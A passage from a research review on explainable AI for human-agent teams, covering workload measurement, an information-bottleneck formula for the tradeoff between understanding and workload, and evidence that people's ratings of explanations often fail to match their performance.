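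The gain in speed is also hard to interpret, because the experiment timed only correct decisions, and with the fuller display a larger share of those were acceptances. If people accept advice faster than they reject it, the average time would fall even if neither kind of decision became quicker.

Half of the participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, labels they had learned meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right. This had no significant effect on overall accuracy. When confidence was lower, people rejected more wrong advice and also more right advice. Unlike the uncertainty notes in the 2016 experiment, the confidence label didn't show which part of the plan to doubt. That may be why it changed how suspicious people were without making their judgments more accurate, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

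People may also use an explanation as a reason not to check the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Those with the more transparent program used the calculator less. Their decisions were no more accurate than the other group's, and their workload was no different.

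### How researchers measure workload

Workload is the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those a person has available. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, divide the measures into three groups:

- *Ratings*, in which people report how demanding the work was. The NASA-TLX has six questions, which cover mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did.
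- *Performance*, such as response time on the main job, or results on a second task that people do alongside it. If they miss more radio calls while reading explanations, the explanations are using attention that the calls need.
- *Physiological signals*, such as heart rate, the electrical properties of the skin and eye movements.

These measures can disagree because people have some choice about how they handle the extra work of reading an explanation. One operator might take 15 seconds per decision with or without an explanation, but stop listening to the radio while she reads it. Her response time would stay the same, but she would do worse on the second task. Her rating might not change either, since ignoring the radio saved her the extra effort. A more conscientious operator would keep listening to the radio, take 20 seconds and rate the session as harder.

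The choice of second task matters too. Sanneman and colleagues describe an influential theory that people have separate pools of mental resources, for example for different senses. If so, reading a chart may interfere with a second task that people have to watch but barely affect one they only have to hear. A study that uses a listening task could therefore miss how much attention the chart takes.

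A workload questionnaire given only at the end of each block of missions can hide a real effect, because it captures only the average. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, participants rated their workload from 1 to 10 after every mission. Those who saw the confidence labels reported more workload when the program was less confident (F(1, 66) = 25.76, p < 0.001). Averaged over all missions, however, their workload did not differ from that of people without labels, apparently because the lighter and heavier missions balanced out.

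Some of the effects are also small. The fuller display in that experiment lowered workload only slightly (d = 0.16 to 0.20). An experiment in which everyone tries both displays needs about 100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size (calculated here from the reported test). Smaller studies that report no difference in workload, including the 2026 cooking-game experiment by Fernandes and Sardinha, can't rule out a change this small in either direction.

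Lower workload may mean that people have stopped checking, so a workload rating means little unless the researchers also report how many errors people caught.

### A formula for the trade-off

Sanneman and colleagues describe the trade-off between understanding and workload mathematically. They borrow the information-bottleneck method, a way of compressing information while keeping the part that matters for some purpose. In their study, the explanation is about an agent's reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the agent gets in each situation. Instead of listing every situation, the explanation sorts them into groups. The method looks for the grouping that maximizes

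I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

The terms are:

- *X* is the full description of a situation, such as the agent's exact position on a map.
- *Y* is what the reader wants to know, here the reward in that situation.
- *Z* is the group to which the explanation assigns the situation.
- *I(Y; Z)* is the informativeness, the number of bits that the group reveals about the reward. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.
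- *I(X; Z)* is the complexity, the number of bits that the group reveals about the exact situation.
- *β* is a number that sets the penalty for complexity. A higher β produces a simpler explanation.

In an invented example, a robot gains one point in each of the two northern zones of a search area, loses one point in each of the two southern zones, and is equally likely to be in any of the four.

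| Groups in the explanation | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Value of the formula if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four zones together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North and south | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| East and west | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Every zone separately | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Dividing the area into north and south is best. Listing every zone doubles the complexity and adds no information about the reward. Dividing it into east and west is as complex as the north-south split but useless, because each half contains one good and one bad zone. A grouping can't contain more bits of information about the reward than about the situation that determines it, so if β is above 1, a single group always scores best under the formula, even though it explains nothing.

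In their experiments, Sanneman and colleagues replaced informativeness with distortion, the average squared error of the best possible guess at the reward given only the group. Unlike informativeness, distortion treats a large error as worse than a small one. In the example, distortion is 0 for the north-south division and 1 for the east-west one.

### Testing the formula on people

Sanneman and colleagues predicted that people would understand less as distortion increased and report more workload as complexity increased. To vary distortion and complexity separately, they made some explanations complex but unhelpful by grouping situations according to something irrelevant, such as the column of the map, as in the east-west division above.

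They ran two online experiments. In the first, 51 people saw heat maps of a 5 × 5 grid with up to eight regions. In one version, the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other it varied at random. In the second experiment, 47 people saw groups of colours whose value depended on how much blue they contained. After the researchers excluded incomplete or inattentive responses, 45 people remained in each experiment.

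Each participant saw two explanations. After each one, they ranked features of the reward function by importance, drew the best route they could find and filled in the NASA-TLX. The table shows rank correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. Asterisks mark results with p < 0.001.

| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and route | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
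| Grid, random | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Grid, steady change | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Colours, steady change | −0.47* | Not significant | 0.24 |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40* | Not significant | 0.18 |

The link between distortion and feature ranking is convincing. The link between complexity and workload is weaker, because only one of its four correlations is significant. However, when the researchers analysed both reward functions together and allowed for differences between people, this link was significant in each experiment (p < 0.001 for the grids and p < 0.05 for the colours).

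The route tasks come closest to testing whether people could act on what they had read. In the grid experiment, the heat map covered the same squares as the route, so participants could read the good squares off the map. In the colour experiment, they had to apply the information to a separate grid, and distortion no longer predicted how well they did. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this extra step as one reason. Another is that some people guessed the best route.

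The experiments had no time limit and no second task, and the explanation was about one reward function. The results support using the formula to choose between explanations that someone can study without time pressure or distraction. They don't show how much complexity an operator can handle while several vehicles are moving. A team would also add dependencies between agents, which these explanations left out.

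The paper also overstates how well earlier research had established the trade-off. It cites the 2021 Minecraft experiment as one of the studies that found explanations increase workload, but that experiment's workload questionnaire showed no significant difference.

### Why some people gain and others slow down

The vehicle operators mostly benefited from explanations without reporting more workload, while explanations seem to have slowed experienced Minecraft players. The formula suggests one reason why explanations can require little extra attention. Replacing an east-west division with a north-south one improves the explanation without making it more complex. Better understanding requires a more complex explanation only when the current one already makes good use of its complexity.

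The formula also leaves out the work that an explanation saves. In the 2024 experiment, participants had to adjust three scores for each vehicle and weigh them against each other. The fuller display showed these calculations, so people who trusted it could skip some of the arithmetic. The effort saved could easily outweigh the effort of reading three small graphs.

Time pressure, relevance and expertise may all help explain the difference between the operators and the players. The comparison below covers studies with different tasks, people and outcomes, and none of these studies tested all three factors as causes.

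Time pressure may explain part of the difference. In the 2024 experiment, the mission waited for up to 25 seconds while the operator read, whereas in Minecraft, reading took time away from building. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested this directly in the vehicle task. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds per decision instead of 25, so even a moderate deadline does some harm. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites the same study as finding that transparency improved accuracy without changing workload, but also made people more inclined to agree with the advice. Time pressure can't explain the whole difference, because arrows that showed an agent's next moves raised scores in a cooking game that never paused.

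Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

The second candidate is whether the explanation is relevant to the decision the person is making. An operator who has to accept or reject a plan can use the reasons for it immediately. A builder who learns why the robot is chopping birch may not have to decide anything about birch for the next minute. The arrows in the cooking game were relevant at every step, since they showed which way to move to avoid a collision. This seems the best of the three candidates, because it fits both the arrows and the vehicle studies. The information-bottleneck experiments also give it some direct support, as people understood the irrelevant groupings poorly even when these were no more complex than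 the useful ones.

Expertise is the reason that fits the evidence least well. The 2024 vehicle paper lists several studies of ship navigators, soldiers, nuclear plant operators and supervisors of automated driving, which generally found that these experts performed better with transparency. They should have performed worse if explanations generally got in the way of skilled people. In one study of navigators, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 participants, who had to interpret information from a system that steers a ship away from collisions and shallow water.

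*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on the same kind of ship system, also found effects on situational awareness and performance but none on workload. Its systematic review of 17 experiments found that transparency had a promising effect on awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise agents. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

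The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the navigators were experts in the decisions the system was making, while the fast Minecraft players were experts only in building.

The studies also measured success differently. Most of the vehicle experiments counted correct decisions, while the Minecraft experiment measured the time taken to finish a house. An explanation that takes a few seconds to read and prevents some mistakes looks like a clear benefit when only correct decisions are counted, but its reading time counts against it when the task is timed.

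## Whether people's ratings match what they can do

Most of the experiments described so far ended with a questionnaire asking people what they thought of the explanations. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and can follow any task, whereas a prediction test needs questions with known answers. If people's ratings matched what they could do, researchers could use the questionnaire alone.

### Where the ratings come from

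Many of these questionnaires go back to a 2018 paper by Hoffman and colleagues, which distinguished the *goodness* of an explanation from users' *satisfaction* with it. Researchers who did not build the system judge goodness with a checklist, in advance and outside any task. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after using it. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) points out that the satisfaction scale shares many items with the checklist, though different people answer them.

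Boggess and colleagues call their seven ratings measures of explanation goodness. But participants gave these ratings after answering questions about the robots, so by Hoffman's definition the ratings measure satisfaction. An independent judge who knows the robots might notice that an explanation leaves out the aerial robot's need for a partner, but a participant who has never heard of that need can't rate the explanation lower for omitting it.

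For each quality, participants in 2022 rated a single statement from 1 to 5. The statements cover at least three different things:

- *Liking*: "The explanations are satisfying."
- *Felt understanding*: the explanations "help me understand how the team of robots completes" its mission.
- *Expected usefulness*: "they help me know how to answer the questions."

Someone can enjoy an animation and feel that they followed it, yet doubt that it would help them supervise the robots. Participants also rated usefulness just after answering the questions, so they were partly remembering how useful the explanation had been, whereas for a new task they would have to predict it.

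The trust statement was that the explanations "let me know how trustworthy the robot team is". A high score doesn't mean that people trusted the robots, because someone who had learned from the explanations that the robots were unreliable should also have agreed with it. Other studies did ask about trust itself, but a higher rating isn't always better. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified.

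People may also not distinguish between the qualities they rate. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios, and the average ratings for completeness, trust, understandability and several other qualities mostly rose and fell together. When all seven ratings rise in a robot-team study, they may therefore be closer to a single result than to seven independent ones.

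### Ratings and results side by side

The table covers the earlier studies that reported both. "Higher" means significantly higher, and the last column applies to the same comparison.

| Study | Comparison | Accuracy or performance | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Plans with reasons and uncertainty, against plans only | More right decisions | Trust higher |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022 | Filtered against unfiltered answers | Higher | All seven higher |
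| Boggess and colleagues, 2025 | "Must" and "may" answers against merged answers | Higher | All seven higher |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2023 | All reasons a plan fails, against the first reason | Higher | Four of seven reported as higher |
| Paleja and colleagues, 2024 | Readable, editable and hidden policies | Best with the hidden neural network | Followed the scores in one of two kitchens |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Arrows against no arrows | Higher in four of five kitchens | Felt predictability higher, satisfaction with the agent not |
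| Boggess and colleagues, 2022 | Chart against animation | Higher | Only completeness higher |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2025 | Whole plans against separate graphs | Higher | Only completeness higher |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Explanations from a tree against those from examples | Better predictions | No significant preference |
| Paleja and colleagues, 2021 | Decision tree against no explanation | No gain in speed | Several higher |
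| Gao and colleagues, 2020 | Explanations timed by the person's plan, against none | Unclear | Highest for helpfulness and efficiency |
| Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026 | Spoken messages against none | No significant difference | Bond with the agent lower |

People's ratings and their performance sometimes rise together, but in several studies one changed while the other hardly did. Only the fast Minecraft builders come close to a contradiction, since they seem to have been slower with explanations even though the whole sample rated the robot with the tree more highly. Small samples may also have hidden some differences in ratings.

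The ratings may follow this pattern because people notice when information is missing, but not when it is hard to extract. The unfiltered answers left out who needed a partner, and people who tried to use them could tell that something was wrong. The animation showed which robots were at the obstacle, so viewers may have felt that they had seen everything. None of the studies tested this idea. The size of the gain in accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, because charts led to far more correct answers than animations but weren't rated much higher.

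### What 286 people thought of an agent's explanations

Most of these papers report group averages, which don't show whether the people who gave high ratings also answered correctly. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, checked this with 286 people recruited online.

Each participant answered 14 common-sense questions, such as which pet fits a description of its care. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each one and was right on nine. One group saw only the suggestions. Seven other groups also saw explanations, and each group saw a different type, such as a small decision tree, a few similar cases or a description of what would have to change for another answer to be right. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study tests forms of explanation, not the programs that generate them. At the end, participants rated the explanations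 on 30 statements, giving up to seven points for each.

The type of explanation significantly affected these ratings, but not accuracy, trust, completion time or how often people followed the agent. However, with about 36 people per group, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy between two groups only if d was about 0.7 or more (calculated here).

Across all participants, ratings of the explanations had a rank correlation of 0.56 with trust and 0.15 with accuracy. Squaring these figures shows that ratings share 31% of their variation with trust and 2% with accuracy (calculated here). Fourteen questions measure accuracy only roughly, and people could answer many of them without the agent, so the link between ratings and understanding may be stronger than the correlation with accuracy suggests. But participants saw the correct answer and their running score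 after every question, so some may have given high ratings because they knew they had done well.

Silva and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that explainability improves performance. A correlation between two things measured in the same people doesn't show that one causes the other, and the groups with explanations were not significantly more accurate than the group without.

Two comparisons suggest that people answer such questionnaires rather loosely. The group that saw no explanations still had to rate "the explanations" and gave them an average of 158 points out of 210. They may have been rating the agent's suggestions instead. The group that saw a table with a probability for each answer gave a lower average, 145. When the researchers replaced such a table with a sentence saying, for example, that 85% of experts agreed, the average was 166 (d = 0.71), although the sentence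 contained fewer numbers.

For each question, participants also rated whether they understood the agent's reasoning and whether they agreed with its suggestion. These two ratings correlated at 0.79, but rated understanding correlated with accuracy at only 0.13. Many people who said they understood the reasoning may have meant little more than that they agreed with the suggestion. Silva and colleagues caution against relying on single statements like these, which would also apply to the seven single statements in the robot-team studies.

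### Higher trust, but no more survivors

*The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, uses a setup closer to the robot teams. In it, 46 students and recent graduates each led a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A search robot explored the site and gave or requested advice, and a rescue robot then carried out the participant's plan.

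For half of the participants, the robots used the types of explanation, such as how confident the robot was, that people in an earlier survey had ranked highest for each situation. For the other half, the program picked the type at random.

| Measure | Adapted explanations | Random explanations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors saved | 36.2% | 34.4% | 0.434 |
| Situational awareness (out of 100) | 83.9 | 82.1 | 0.46 |
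| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.016 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 7) | 5.87 | 5.07 | 0.046 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 5.33 | 0.006 |

The site had 21 survivors, so the teams with adapted explanations saved about 0.4 more on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half a survivor fewer to 1.3 more (both calculated here), which makes a large benefit unlikely. The awareness result is less informative because Kap paused the mission only once to ask questions and marked the answers generously. Someone who placed the robot at position (15, 15) when it was at (30, 30) still got six points out of ten. Every participant scored above 60, so the test could hardly distinguish people who followed the robots closely from those who didn't.

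The ratings are also less conclusive than they look. Kap compared the groups on eight main outcomes. After a Bonferroni correction, the differences in trust and satisfaction would no longer be significant, and the difference in felt understanding would only just remain so (this report's calculation).

The study's design makes a gap between ratings and results likely. Kap chose the adapted explanations because people had ranked them highly, so it is not surprising that other people liked them. Both groups also got the same amount of information, so the adapted explanations offered little extra help in saving anyone.

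The group with adapted explanations reported more trust but followed the robot's advice less often, an average of 4.7 times compared with 6.2 (p = 0.038). The medians printed in the thesis show the opposite, probably because they were swapped. Kap suggests that these leaders understood the advice better and could therefore decide when to ignore it. Whatever the reason, researchers who want to know whether people will follow a robot need to count how often they do. Trust also did not significantly predict how many survivors a team saved, but gaming experience did. Ratings of satisfaction and understanding predicted trust ratings.

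Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their 2020 study of decisions about food. People made the decisions with help from a simulated AI, and their ratings of trust and preference did not predict how accurate those decisions were. Because the ratings and the accuracy came from the same task, this is stronger evidence than a mismatch between two tasks.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an argument that studies of human-AI teams should measure team performance, because neither ratings nor tests of people's mental models predict it well. The paper itself measures satisfaction and comprehension, which is reasonable because the explanations it evaluates are not intended for teamwork.

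### Why people can feel that they understand

One likely cause is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to believe that they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. The drop was smaller for facts, procedures and the plots of films.

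Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they can work out from the visible parts of an object, such as a bicycle, for knowledge they already have. Consistent with this, people were more overconfident about devices with a larger proportion of visible parts.

An explanation on a screen could produce the same feeling. Someone watching an animation sees two robots arrive at an obstacle and the obstacle disappear, and finds nothing puzzling. They may notice the gap in their knowledge only when asked what the first robot would do if the second were late. The 2002 experiments were not about AI, so applying them to robot teams is an inference. The illusion also can't explain everything in the table, because it concerns how well people feel they understand something, and they may like or dislike an explanation for unrelated reasons.

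The order of the questions probably matters. Answering prediction questions before giving ratings, as in the 2022 robot-team study, may already make some people less sure of themselves, but people can guess at a multiple-choice question and move on. To expose the illusion, researchers could ask participants to write down what each robot will do in a new situation before giving their ratings, then compare those ratings with the ratings of people who wrote nothing.

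In the 2025 robot-team studies, participants knew their scores before they gave their ratings. Knowing one's score may make ratings match accuracy more closely, although most ratings still did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary.

Feedback also changes what a rating measures, because people who know their scores will partly report those scores. An operator who misreads a summary may not find out for some time, and until then has only a feeling of having understood it. Ratings collected before feedback would be a better guide to that operator's confidence. Researchers could collect ratings before and after feedback and report how much they differ.

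### What ratings can reveal

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that researchers test what people can do and also ask for their ratings, partly because ratings may indicate whether people will adopt a system. People can often switch off an assistant they dislike, even if it would help them.

People can prefer one AI teammate to another even when they score about as well with both. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints. Participants played with an agent that followed hand-written rules and with one that had learned its policy, without knowing which was which. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred the rule-based agent on nearly all the ratings and generally had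 a negative view of the learned one. Neither agent explained itself, so explanations can't have caused the gap between preference and score.

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) used Overcooked-AI to examine what such preferences depend on. In their first experiment, 59 people compared two agents in five kitchens. In four of the kitchens, most people preferred the agent they scored higher with. Ratings and preferences therefore do contain some information about performance.

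In the second experiment, 116 people played with agents that could favour or avoid certain jobs, such as putting onions in the pot. These settings were either hidden, displayed or under the person's control. After each round, people rated the agent on scales with 21 steps. McDonald and Gonzalez then compared the conditions after adjusting for the score:

- Displaying the settings raised felt predictability by 1.8 steps, but had no significant effect on enjoyment or rated effectiveness.
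- Letting people choose the settings raised felt predictability by 2.1 steps, rated effectiveness by 1.6 and enjoyment by 1.4.

The displayed settings, a simple kind of explanation, made the agent seem more predictable but not more enjoyable, so people's sense of understanding an agent can change separately from how much they like it. Nobody tested whether people could predict the agent any better. When participants chose a partner for the last round, they favoured the agent they could control, which they had also rated most enjoyable and effective.

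In three of the five kitchens, people also tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value predictability over points. But after only three rounds with the controls, people may not have discovered which settings scored best.

Questionnaires can also reveal drawbacks that don't affect the result. In the 2026 cooking game, for example, people felt a weaker bond with the speaking agent. In the Delft study, some participants wrote that the explanations were too long, and two found it hard to follow the map and the chat box at once. These complaints would not have shown up in the number of survivors, but they could matter a great deal in a job that lasts for hours.

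A rating is good evidence that people like an explanation, feel that they understand it or find it tiring, at least for similar people doing a similar task. It is weaker evidence that they will keep using the system; their actual choice of partner would be better evidence. On its own, a rating can't show that people can predict the agents, that they would notice a false explanation or that the team will do better.

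Ratings are more useful when the same people also take a test, because researchers can then check whether their confidence is justified. Suppose people predict correctly 60% of the time with either of two displays, but are much surer of their answers with one of them. Gyevnar and Towers warn that such mistaken confidence can leave people worse off than those who had no explanation. An operator who knows she is unsure may check where the ground robots are before sending the aerial robot to the victim, while one who is wrongly confident will probably send it straight away.
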